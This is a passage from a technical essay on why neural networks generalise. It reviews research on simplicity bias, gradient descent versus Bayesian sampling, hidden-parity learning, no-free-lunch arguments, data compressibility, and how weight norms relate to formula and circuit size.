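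On MNIST, though, whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more data depends on how we measure it. As the training set grows from 30 to 600 images, the gap in accuracy falls from 30 points to 13.5, but guessing goes from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Ebtekar and colleagues cite this paper and Chiang and colleagues as finding that random search generalises well. It does compared with chance, which would give 10% accuracy, but with 600 images gradient descent was 5 to 14 points more accurate in every comparison.

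In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study what gradient descent adds in a problem simple enough for proofs. Their networks learn a table of numbers from a few measurements of it. The true table has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others. The network represents the table as a product of several weight matrices, and its width is the size of the inner matrices. They prove that as the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data, while earlier theorems show that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the table well.

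In the simplest case, the network is a product of two matrices, and each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. When the network is very wide, the entries become independent draws from a bell curve, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. The prior does not favour low-rank matrices, so the bias toward them must come from gradient descent. Depth has the opposite effect, because a long product of random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one. Alexander and colleagues prove that with enough layers, guessing can generalise perfectly. Whether an architecture needs gradient descent to generalise can therefore depend on its width and depth.

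### Objections that concern weights

Some well-known evidence against the Bayesian view concerns the distribution of weights. This evidence refutes the claim about functions only if different weights also compute different functions.

The cold-posterior effect suggests that SGD does not simply draw from the Bayesian posterior over weights. That posterior is proportional to the prior probability of each setting of the weights, multiplied by the probability that the setting gives to the training labels. It can be raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. If one setting is 8 times as probable as another at T = 1, it is 64 times as probable at T = 1/2. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues sampled networks at various temperatures and averaged their predictions. Temperatures well below 1 worked best, and at T = 1, the true Bayesian posterior, the predictions were worse than those of SGD.

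But Wenzel and colleagues tested a different posterior from the one in the claim. At T = 1, a setting of the weights that gets some training labels wrong keeps some probability. P_B(f|S) gives it none, so in its treatment of the data it resembles a very cold posterior. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior much more accurately and found that T = 1 worked well. They attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and which a simple Bayesian calculation doesn't handle correctly. Another of their results is a better objection to the claim. The Bayesian networks did well on ordinary test images but worse than networks trained with SGD on corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images. The two methods therefore produce different functions, and a test on images like the training images would not reveal the difference.

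Another objection is that SGD may not sample from a Bayesian posterior, even if it runs for a long time. Mingard and colleagues note that gradient descent would do so in the long run if its random noise were equal in every direction. But the noise in SGD comes from the choice of examples and is stronger in some directions than in others. Liu Ziyin and co-authors proved that the resulting stationary distribution, which further training leaves unchanged, can differ sharply from the posterior.

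A network with two weights, u and v, that multiplies its input by uv shows how. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product uv on the current example, and let η be the step size. One step changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu. Expanding the squares gives

new u² − new v² = (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²).

If the examples disagree slightly, g is not zero on individual examples even when the product is right on average. With small steps, the factor in the first bracket is therefore repeatedly slightly below 1, so u and v end up equal in size. A Bayesian posterior doesn't have this tendency and keeps some probability on unequal pairs such as u = 3 and v = 1. But every pair with the same product computes the same function, so this difference alone doesn't affect the claim about functions.

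With large steps, the noise can also change the function. Suppose u and v are equal and close to zero, so that each step multiplies both by 1 − ηg, and this factor is 1.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.1, so the average gradient would make the weights grow. But one step of each kind multiplies them by 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, so in the long run they almost certainly shrink to zero. The network then outputs 0 for every input, although larger weights would fit the data better. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their networks as soon as they fitted the data, well before any stationary distribution, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens in practice.

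### Parity over a hidden subset

The strongest counterexample concerns functions directly. Each input consists of n bits coded as −1 and +1, and its label y is the product of the bits in a fixed subset chosen at random. Up to sign, y is the parity of those bits. The learner sees random inputs with correct labels but doesn't know the subset.

To see what gradient descent can learn from these labels, let p be the network's output and let the loss be the average of (p − y)². The slope of the loss with respect to a weight w is the average of

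2(p − y) · ∂p/∂w,

where ∂p/∂w is how much the output changes when w changes slightly. The labels affect this slope only through the average of y · ∂p/∂w, which is the correlation between the label and ∂p/∂w. Products over two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A single function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated ones, and the squares of its correlations with all 2^n products add up to its own mean square. So for a random subset, the expected square of the part of the slope that depends on the labels is only 1/2^n of the mean square of ∂p/∂w.

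For any architecture with 50 inputs, this part of the slope is typically 2^(−25), or about 3 × 10^(−8), of the usual size of ∂p/∂w. That is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Estimating it would take about 2^50, or 10^15, random examples, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number. With fewer examples, training proceeds almost exactly as it would with any other subset, and the network's predictions on new inputs remain no better than chance.

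A Bayesian learner with the same network would need far fewer examples. One hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons, with 2,601 weights in total, can compute the parity of any subset of 50 inputs. As a rough estimate, a random draw puts each weight in the required range about one time in a million. P(f) is then at least 10^(−6 × 2,601), or about 2^(−52,000). By the same argument that limits the universal prior's wrong guesses, a learner that starts with this prior and always predicts the more probable label makes at most about 52,000 mistakes. Gradient descent on the same network would do no better than chance for something like 10^15 examples.

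The prior therefore doesn't explain this failure, because it gives the function more than enough probability and gradient descent still can't find it. In transformers with long inputs, by contrast, the prior also works against parity, as Hahn and Rofin showed. The volume of a function's region in parameter space doesn't determine whether any slope leads there. The heuristic about basins of attraction fails here because the landscape is almost flat.

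The problem is also easy for a different algorithm. Let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 for inputs in the subset and 0 for the others, and return to coding the inputs as 0 and 1. Each example is then an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the input 110 gives 1, 011 gives 1 and 111 gives 0:

- s1 + s2 = 1
- s2 + s3 = 1
- s1 + s2 + s3 = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s3 = 1. The second then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1, so the subset contains the first and third inputs. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. For 50 inputs, 60 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%, and a computer solves the equations in a fraction of a second.

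Gaussian elimination requires error-free labels. Errors accumulate when equations are added, so if a tenth of the labels are wrong, a sum of 25 equations is right only about 50.2% of the time. Cryptographers have built codes on the assumption that no fast method exists for large noisy problems of this kind, and nobody has found one. The noiseless version is therefore better evidence against gradient descent.

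The hardness result assumes that the inputs are uniformly random and that the designer doesn't know the subset, since anyone who did could build it into the initial weights. The number of possible subsets must also be large. If the subset contains 3 of 50 inputs, there are only 19,600 possibilities, the signal is around 1% of the usual size, and networks can learn the function in practice. The result also requires gradients that average over many examples or contain some noise or rounding error. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that this last condition matters. With one example per step and enough precision, a specially constructed network, unlike one with ordinary random weights, can use its weights as a computer's memory, and SGD can then carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination.

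### Staircases and the order of learning

Gradient descent can learn a complicated product of inputs if the target also contains the steps that lead up to it. In 2021, Abbe and colleagues introduced staircase functions to study this. An example with inputs of −1 and +1 is

y = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

If a single neuron's weights start at zero but its threshold does not, the label-dependent part of the slope for each weight w_j is the average of y · x_j · a. Here a measures how strongly the neuron responds to a small change in its total input.

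1. At the start, a is the same for every input. The average of y · x1 is 1, because of the first term, while the averages of y · x2 and y · x3 are 0. Only w1 grows.
2. The neuron's total now depends on x1, so a does too and contains a multiple of x1. The average of y · x2 · x1 is 1, because of the second term, so w2 begins to grow.
3. Now a generally contains a multiple of x1x2 as well, and the third term makes w3 grow.

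If the target is x1x2x3 alone, all three averages are zero at the start and the weights never move. Small random starting weights would provide a weak signal, but that signal shrinks rapidly as the product includes more variables.

This order of difficulty is the reverse of what description length would suggest. Specifying the parity of 10 hidden inputs out of 50 takes about 33 bits, which identify the subset. Specifying a ten-step staircase takes about 55 bits, because the order of the inputs matters too. On an ordinary reference machine, the universal prior would therefore give a particular parity roughly 3.6 million times the weight of a particular staircase that ends in it. Gradient descent can learn the staircase easily, but on the parity its signal is typically no more than a hundred-thousandth of the usual size. Zhou and colleagues' transformers that wrote down the running parity succeeded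 for a similar reason. Each intermediate result was part of the training target and gave the gradient a usable signal.

Networks also tend to learn in stages on ordinary data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* cites Arpit and colleagues, who found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that early in training, a network improves mostly by learning what a linear classifier could have learned, and that it learns more complex functions later. Spectral bias is the same tendency with frequencies, where networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts.

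Learning simple functions first could also explain the results of Mingard and colleagues. A procedure that tries simple functions first and stops as soon as it fits the data will end at a fairly simple function, whether or not the prior favours it. On images of digits and clothing, the prior and the order of learning probably favour many of the same functions, so we can't tell from the close agreement there which of them is responsible. The results for networks that kept training for 64 more passes are some evidence that early stopping isn't the whole explanation.

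Gradient descent does not supply a useful bias in every architecture, however. The network that Teney and colleagues built with no preference among frequencies could be trained but generalised badly. In wide matrix factorisation, gradient descent does add a bias that the prior lacks. The bias it adds or removes therefore depends on how the architecture arranges functions in weight space, and in particular on whether gradient descent can reach a given function from typical starting weights by small steps that each reduce the loss.

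Because of hidden parities, no reference machine can make the universal prior match ordinary gradient training across a whole family of growing networks. For any fixed machine, the universal prior learns the parity of a hidden subset of n inputs after at most about n mistakes, plus a constant that doesn't depend on n. The number of examples that gradient descent needs grows exponentially with n, so it exceeds this bound once n is large enough. Limiting the running time of the prior's programs would not remove the difference, because Gaussian elimination solves the problem with a short, fast program. For a network of one fixed size, the constant could be large enough to hide the mismatch.

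## Why does the bias suit real data?

Gradient descent fails to learn the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits, yet it produces networks that do well on photographs, speech and text. No bias can help on every problem, so the difference must come from a match between the networks' bias and these data.

### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has seen the correct outputs of one of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs on 00 and 01, and must predict its outputs on 10 and 11. Four functions fit what the learner has seen, one for each possible pair of remaining outputs. Whatever the learner predicts, one of these functions matches both predictions, two match one, and one matches neither. If all four are equally likely, the average accuracy on the two unseen inputs is 50%.

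The same count works for any learner, any number of inputs and any training set. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner is exactly 50% accurate on inputs outside its training data. Wolpert and Schaffer each proved this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the mid-1990s.

A learner that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others, and parity can be one of these. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained deep networks to compute the parity of five inputs, using half of the 32 possible input strings. The networks predicted the other half less accurately than random guessing. A bias towards low sensitivity would explain this, because a learner that expects similar strings to have the same output will usually be wrong about parity.

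But a learner can do much better on a few functions by doing only slightly worse on each of the others. If it is right 90% of the time on one function in a million, it needs only one extra mistake in every 2.5 million predictions on the rest to bring its average over all functions back to 50%. Simple functions are rare, so a learner that favours them loses little accuracy on the others and gains a lot if real problems usually involve simple functions.

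That condition is essential, because any short list of hypotheses reduces the number of accidental fits, even if the hypotheses are complex. For example, with seven binary inputs, only about one function in 200 million outputs 1 on exactly 32 of the 128 strings. Most of these functions look random, but a learner that knew its target was among them could expect to beat chance. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity must be justified by some prior knowledge about the data.

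### Turning the bias down

To test whether simplicity bias causes good generalisation, we need to change the bias and see how generalisation changes. This is difficult with ReLU networks, whose prior hardly depends on the size of the random weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same study, used tanh networks instead. Tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly straight around zero.

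Let σ be the scale of the random weights. When σ is small, the neurons stay on the straight part of the activation curve, and different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. Physicists call this the ordered regime. When σ is large, most neurons reach the flat ends of the curve and act like switches, so small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This is the chaotic regime.

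We can calculate how fast this happens in an extreme case, a very wide network with huge weights and no thresholds. Every neuron then outputs almost exactly −1 or 1. If two inputs produce values with correlation c in one layer, the correlation in the next layer is

(2/π) · arcsin(c).

The correlation between two similar inputs falls from 0.9 to 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two and 0.015 after ten, so their outputs are almost unrelated. With infinitely many layers, the outputs on different inputs become independent, every truth table is equally likely, and no bias remains.

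For their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used networks with seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 neurons. At σ = 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network. At σ = 8, the bias was weaker but still strong, and they estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. They trained networks at both values of σ on 64 of the 128 input strings, stopped when the networks made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function.

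On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made significantly more errors than those with σ = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the data did no better than chance on any target. Networks with σ = 1 most often erred by finding a function simpler than the target, while those with σ = 8 typically found a more complex one.

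### Why a factor of 10^25 is too small

The weaker bias fails because there are so many complex functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K, since there are 2^K programs of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−K) = 1,

which is the same for every K. The bias just offsets the growth in the number of functions, so a random network is as likely to be simple as complex.

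If the probability of a function falls as 2^(−αK), with α slightly below 1, the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K), which grows with K. For example, if α is 0.8, a particular function with K = 20 is 2^80, or about 10^24, times as likely as a particular function with K = 120. But all the functions with K = 120 together are about a million times as likely as all those with K = 20.

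This makes a large difference to learning. Suppose the target function has complexity K = 20, the learner has seen 32 examples, and complexities run from 0 to 127. A wrong function fits each example by luck about half the time, so about one wrong function in 2^32 fits all 32.

- With α = 1, the surviving wrong functions have a total weight of 128 × 2^(−32), or 2^(−25). The target has a weight of 2^(−20), so it gets about 97% of the posterior.
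- With α = 0.8, the target's weight rises to 2^(−16), but the surviving wrong functions together weigh about 5,000 times as much. Nearly all of this weight belongs to complex functions that fit the data by accident.

The second learner would need about 50 examples to do as well as the first does with 32.

In the tanh networks, the average function has a probability of 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39). At σ = 8, the simplest functions are 10^25 times more likely than that, but their probability is still only about 3 × 10^(−14), so each would turn up roughly once in 30 trillion random networks. When Mingard and colleagues sampled 100 million random networks at each scale, the distribution of complexities was nearly flat for σ = 1 but rose steeply towards complex functions for σ = 8.

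Another experiment tested what happens when the learner rejects every function above some limit on complexity. For a learner with no bias, the error grew steadily as the limit rose above the target's complexity. For networks with σ = 1 it hardly changed, because these networks rarely found complex functions. In 10,000 samples with one target and 100 training examples, networks with σ = 1 found only solutions with a Lempel–Ziv complexity below about 70, while networks with σ = 8 found only solutions above that.

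Mingard and colleagues' measurements don't fully support their claim that the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions. They measured Lempel–Ziv complexity, which reached 179 for truth tables of 128 bits, while K can't be much above 128. The number of functions therefore doesn't double with each unit on their scale, and a curve that is flat on that scale could slope on another. The contrast between σ = 1 and σ = 8 is more secure, since it also appeared when they measured the balance between 0s and 1s or the length of the shortest logical formula.

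### Predicting what training finds

Larger initial weights also change the path that gradient descent takes, so the prior may not be what makes networks with σ = 8 generalise worse. To check this, Mingard and colleagues tried to predict the results of training from the prior alone. Let ε(f) be the share of all inputs on which the function f is wrong. It then fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε(f))^m. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for instance, fits 32 examples about 3% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of f, averaged over training sets, is roughly proportional to

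P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m.

There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so they grouped functions by complexity. For each complexity, they averaged the second factor over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied that average by the total prior probability of that complexity. The product reproduced the main features of the complexities that trained networks reached, at both weight scales and for several targets and training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

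This calculation involves no training, so its success is good evidence that the prior explains most of the difference between the two scales. But it predicts only how complex the learned functions are, and it requires knowing the target in advance.

The same pattern appeared when Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose with larger initial weights and with more layers. Randomising 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks.

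### How simple are real data?

The argument so far requires real data to be simple, and some evidence suggests that they are. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that the laws of physics tend to produce mathematically simple functions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that the images vary in only about 15 independent ways. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each, the estimate is about 35.

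Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured simplicity by compressing the data. A standard compression program reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the collection's contents, the program could reduce it only to 837 megabytes.

They then used neural networks to compress the labels of a dataset, given the inputs. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of p, the label takes about −log2 p bits. At a probability of 0.9 that is 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label with two equally likely values. To recover the labels, one also needs the classifier itself, so the full cost is

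bits for the labels + bits for the weights + bits for the decoding program.

To keep the second term small, Goldblum and colleagues trained only 250 to 5,000 numbers, which determined all the weights, and then rounded those numbers. The decoding program took about 2.5 kilobytes. Even with the numbers and the program included, the networks compressed the labels of most of the tables tested, including records of flight delays and clicks on advertisements, to well below the size of a direct list. Networks designed for images did the same for the CIFAR-10 labels.

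The same accounting gives another version of the no-free-lunch theorem. A million random labels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, almost certainly take about a million bits to describe. A classifier that takes 20,000 bits to describe can therefore save at most about 20,000 bits on the labels, or 0.02 bits per label. No classifier of moderate size can predict a large set of random labels much better than chance, so datasets on which small classifiers succeed must be far from random.

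Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a vision network's bias is useful outside vision. They turned each row of a table into an image, with one pixel per feature, and trained a small convolutional network on these images. Such networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but here neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still generalised well, and a theoretical bound based on their compressed size came close to their test error. The bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than in training. For example, if a network compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million examples, there is a 99% chance that its error on new data will be within 6 percentage points of its training error.

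Goldblum and colleagues attribute the success on tabular data almost entirely to a preference for simple solutions. The bound shows that a short description is enough to guarantee good generalisation. But they made the descriptions short by restricting and rounding the weights, so the bound is weaker evidence that ordinary training prefers functions with short descriptions.

### Number sequences and language models

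For language models, Goldblum and colleagues designed a small language in which they could calculate complexity exactly. Its expressions combine the number 2 and the position i in the sequence, counting from 0, using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest binary code for an expression that generates it.

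In one experiment, the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity, roughly as it would under Solomonoff's prior. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to simple sequences. However, GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text written by people, and the language used to measure complexity consists of familiar arithmetic. That language also leaves out many sequences that a universal machine would find simple. A short program with a loop can print the powers of 2 forever, but no expression in this language can generate them, because the value of any fixed expression grows no faster than some power of i, the position in the sequence.

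To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, one experiment used GPT-2 models with random weights to generate sequences of two symbols. It measured the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 010101… has a complexity of 2. Among sequences of length 10, simple ones were more common than chance would predict.

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
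|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 with random weights, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that trained and untrained models both prefer simple sequences. With so many samples, the untrained models' preference is certainly real, but it is less than 0.4 on a scale of 100, while training lowers the average by 37 to 52. By this measure, almost all of the bias comes from the training data. But the measure detects only repetition. A sequence that is 90% zeros in no particular order compresses to about half its length, yet usually has no short repeating block. Random GPT-2 models may therefore favour kinds of simplicity that the measure misses, as Teney and colleagues' results with compressed sequences suggest.

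### Are both simple in the same language?

If real data are simple and networks prefer simple functions, it seems to follow that networks suit real data. But this holds only if both are simple in the same language. Mingard and colleagues give an example where they are not, with two functions of five inputs:

- The truth table 0011 repeated eight times copies the fourth input.
- The truth table 1001 repeated eight times outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal.

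Both tables split into four words in either direction, so both have a Lempel–Ziv complexity of 20. After training on 16 of the 32 strings, networks with σ = 1 learned the first function but generalised much less well on the second, which never appeared in 100 million random networks. The second function is the parity of two inputs with its output reversed, and its average sensitivity is twice that of the first. The networks are biased towards the first function even though the two have equal Lempel–Ziv complexity. More data can overcome this bias. With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 strings for training, the networks generalised well on the same pattern and on full parity.

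Goldblum and colleagues' label compression uses a 2.5-kilobyte translator, about 20,000 bits, that lets an ordinary computer read descriptions written as network weights. Any labels that a compact network predicts well therefore also have a short description in an ordinary programming language, at most about 20,000 bits longer than the network's. No such translator exists in the other direction. The labels in the hidden parity problem have a very short program, but gradient descent can't learn them.

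Functions that networks learn easily are therefore a subset of those that short programs can compute. This explains the networks' success only if real data fall mostly within that subset, which low K does not guarantee. Experiments on images suggest a more specific match, between the data and a preference for low sensitivity. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by a form of sensitivity, how often a small change to an image changes its label. A photograph of a dog with a few altered pixels is still a photograph of a dog, so a learner that prefers low sensitivity will suit such data even if it has no preference for short programs.

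Selection may also make the match between the bias and real data look closer than it is. Engineers keep the architectures that work on their data, and researchers are more likely to publish on problems where networks succeed. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks across the sciences means the networks' bias reflects something deep about the natural world. Testing this would require problems that nobody had chosen with networks in mind.

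### When simplicity misleads

A bias towards simplicity can do harm even on real data. In 2020, Shah and colleagues argued that the bias may be too strong, and that networks may ignore complex features even when these are more reliable than simple ones. More data can help only if the simple feature sometimes fails in training.

Suppose a simple cue gives the right label 99% of the time, while a rule that takes 50 more bits to describe is always right. With 100 examples, a learner can use the cue and memorise the one exception, which takes about 7 bits, so a prior of 2^(−K) strongly favours the cue. With 1,000 examples, there are about ten exceptions and listing them takes about 78 bits, so the prior favours the reliable rule.

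A learner can therefore benefit from preferring simple functions, as long as it can still use complex ones when the data require them. Goldblum and colleagues demonstrated this by combining GoogLeNet, a small vision network, with ViT, a larger transformer. They took a weighted average of the two networks' outputs and added a penalty for relying on the transformer.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
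|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and came within about three points of that network on CIFAR-100.

But if the cue never fails in training, more examples of the same kind don't help. If every training photograph of a boat also shows water, a network may learn to detect water and then fail on a boat in a car park. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The universal prior has the same weakness. If the program for detecting water is 50 bits shorter than the one for recognising boats, the prior favours the shortcut by a factor of 2^50, however many such photographs are in the training data.

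Mingard and colleagues regard the harms that Shah and colleagues describe as mainly second-order effects, because those harms don't bear on why large networks generalise at all. That is reasonable for accuracy on data like the training data, but a network that relies on a shortcut can fail completely when conditions change.

Other harms come from the network's own kind of simplicity. In *Trapped by simplicity*, transformers trained on noisy inputs learned a function that was not sensitive enough to changes in its input. A predictor that preferred short programs would not necessarily make the same mistake, since highly sensitive functions such as parity can have very short programs.

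## Do small weights amount to short programs?

Lempel–Ziv complexity and sensitivity describe the function that a network computes, but we can also look for simplicity in the network's weights. Engineers usually train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so pushes down the weight norm, a measure of the weights' total size. The most common norm uses the sum of the squared weights. More generally, we can add up |w|^p over all the weights w, for any p ≥ 1.

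Weight decay usually improves generalisation, sometimes long after the network fits its training data perfectly. In grokking, a network memorises its examples, does badly on new data for a long time, and then starts to generalise without seeing more examples. If a small weight norm meant a short program, weight decay would be a rough search for short programs, which could explain why it helps. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that other parts of training, such as early stopping and the noise in stochastic gradient descent, also favour small norms.

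A small norm alone doesn't limit how much information a network holds, because a single weight between 0 and 1 could store a library in its digits. But suppose every weight is a multiple of some smallest size δ. Each non-zero weight then adds at least δ^p to the sum in the p-norm, so a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights, and therefore few connections. The functions those connections can express depend on the architecture.

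### Two layers and logical formulas

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a network for which this question has an exact answer. The network has n binary inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose incoming weights are −1, 0 or 1, and one output. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the proof and the experiments.

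Each hidden neuron has a fixed threshold, 1 minus the number of its weights that equal 1. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 on x1 and −1 on x2 has a threshold of 0, so its total is x1 − x2. This is 1 when x1 is on and x2 is off, and otherwise 0 or −1. After the ReLU, the neuron therefore computes "x1 and not x2". In general, the total is 1 minus the number of conditions that the input violates, so each neuron computes an AND. The output neuron checks whether any hidden neuron is active, which is an OR. The network is therefore a DNF formula, and every DNF formula gives such a network. (An extra sign lets the network negate the whole formula.)

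"Exactly one of x1 and x2" needs two hidden neurons, one for "x1 and not x2" and one for "x2 and not x1", which together have four non-zero input weights. Inputs also appear four times in its shortest DNF formula. If we measure a formula's length by counting these appearances instead of its terms, the smallest first-layer norm of any network that computes a function is exactly the length of the function's shortest DNF formula.

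Parity has the longest formula. For seven inputs, it has 64 terms that each mention all seven inputs, which makes 448 mentions, although the truth table has only 128 bits. Random weights rarely produce parity. With four inputs and eight hidden neurons, each neuron must hold a different one of parity's eight terms, so only 8! of the 3^32 weight settings work, or about 2 in 100 billion. Mingard drew 100 million random settings and found all but 631 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, and parity was among those missing.

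He then trained networks with seven inputs and 128 hidden neurons. Gradient descent can't adjust weights limited to −1, 0 and 1, so he used Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes random changes and tends to accept those that reduce the training error. With weight decay, it also tends to accept those that reduce the norm. In the long run, weight decay multiplies the posterior probability of each function by roughly e^(−λL), where L is the length of the function's shortest formula and λ is the strength of the penalty. This approximation assumes that the smallest networks for a function account for most of its probability. With a weak penalty they may not, because larger networks for the same function far outnumber them.

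The targets were parities of k of the seven inputs. Weight decay improved accuracy on new inputs for every k up to 4. At k = 4 the network reached 100%, and its first layer contained exactly the eight terms of the shortest formula. An idealised learner that always picks the shortest formula fitting the data did only slightly better. Without weight decay, the network never beat chance for k = 6 or 7, and adding weight decay did not solve the problem.

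For full parity, a learner that minimises the norm can even get worse with more data. With four inputs, the truth table of parity is

0110 1001 1001 0110.

A learner that has seen the first four entries fits them with the parity of the last two inputs, so it predicts 0110 for each remaining block and is right on 4 of the 12 unseen entries. After eight entries, the shortest formula that fits is the parity of the last three inputs, which predicts 0110 1001 for the second half and is wrong on every entry. A short program computes full parity, so in this architecture a small norm does not correspond to a short program.

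These experiments are small and don't use gradient descent, though Mingard found similar learning curves with a greedy method that resembles it. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) provide some evidence from gradient methods in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*. They trained networks on formulas that use each input at most once. Many networks could fit the data perfectly, but training produced compact ones whose neurons matched the terms of the formula.

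### Deep networks and circuits

A deeper network can reuse intermediate results, as a circuit can. With this reuse, the parity of seven inputs needs only six XOR gates instead of a formula of length 448. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) connects circuit size to the weights of residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to its input. The paper's networks can have any depth, width and weights.

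A ResNet outputs real numbers, which a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the function f with a typical error of ε. Jacot classifies functions by how fast this number grows as the error shrinks:

C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ).

Halving the error multiplies the right-hand side by 2^γ. For comparison, the Monte Carlo method estimates an average from random samples and needs four times as many samples to halve its error, which corresponds to γ = 2. Jacot calls the case γ > 2 "harder than Monte Carlo".

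In this regime, computing an average of functions takes surprisingly few gates. Suppose f is the average of a thousand functions, each with a circuit of the allowed size. Computing all of them would take a thousand times as many gates as computing one. Averaging a random sample instead would take about ε^(−2) circuits, each with about ε^(−γ) gates. Jacot's proof reduces this by splitting every function into a rough approximation and a series of finer and finer corrections. We can then sample many of the rough approximations, which need few gates, and only a few of the finest corrections, which need large circuits but change the result very little. If γ is greater than 2, the finest corrections account for most of the gates, and the average needs about as many gates as a single function, up to a constant factor that depends only on γ.

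The functions within a given budget therefore form an approximately convex set: a mixture of functions in the set also belongs to it, up to that constant. On a convex set, a learner can in principle improve its solution gradually without getting stuck. Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data, by contrast, is normally a discrete problem, and no known algorithm does much better than trying every circuit.

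Jacot places language models far inside this regime. In his theory, the error after training on N examples falls as N^(−2/(2+γ)), so a measured exponent of 0.095 for language models implies a γ of about 19, although he gives 18. The comparison is loose because his formula is for squared error, and language models are usually trained with a different loss.

His norm gives more importance to weights with more influence on the output, unlike the norm that ordinary weight decay reduces. In a simplified version, let a_i be the size of weight i multiplied by how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight, and let R be the sum of the a_i. The following argument shows that a network with a small R is close to a small circuit.

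1. Replace weight i with a random number of equal pieces, q_i pieces on average, each 1/q_i of the original weight. The weight keeps the same average value, but if q_i is small it usually gets no pieces and disappears.
2. The mean squared error this causes is approximately the sum of a_i²/q_i.
3. Choose q_i = a_i · R/ε². The mean squared error is then ε², and the expected number of remaining weights is at most R²/ε².

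For instance, if R is 10 and we accept an error of 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, however large the original network is. A circuit of similar size can simulate this smaller network. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated definition of R, because the approximation in step 2 leaves out interactions between the changes.

In the opposite direction, Jacot turns circuits into ResNets. He represents bits as −1 and 1, and replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. A few ReLU neurons can compute each of these. For real-valued inputs, the network evaluates the circuit at nearby points on a grid and interpolates between the results.

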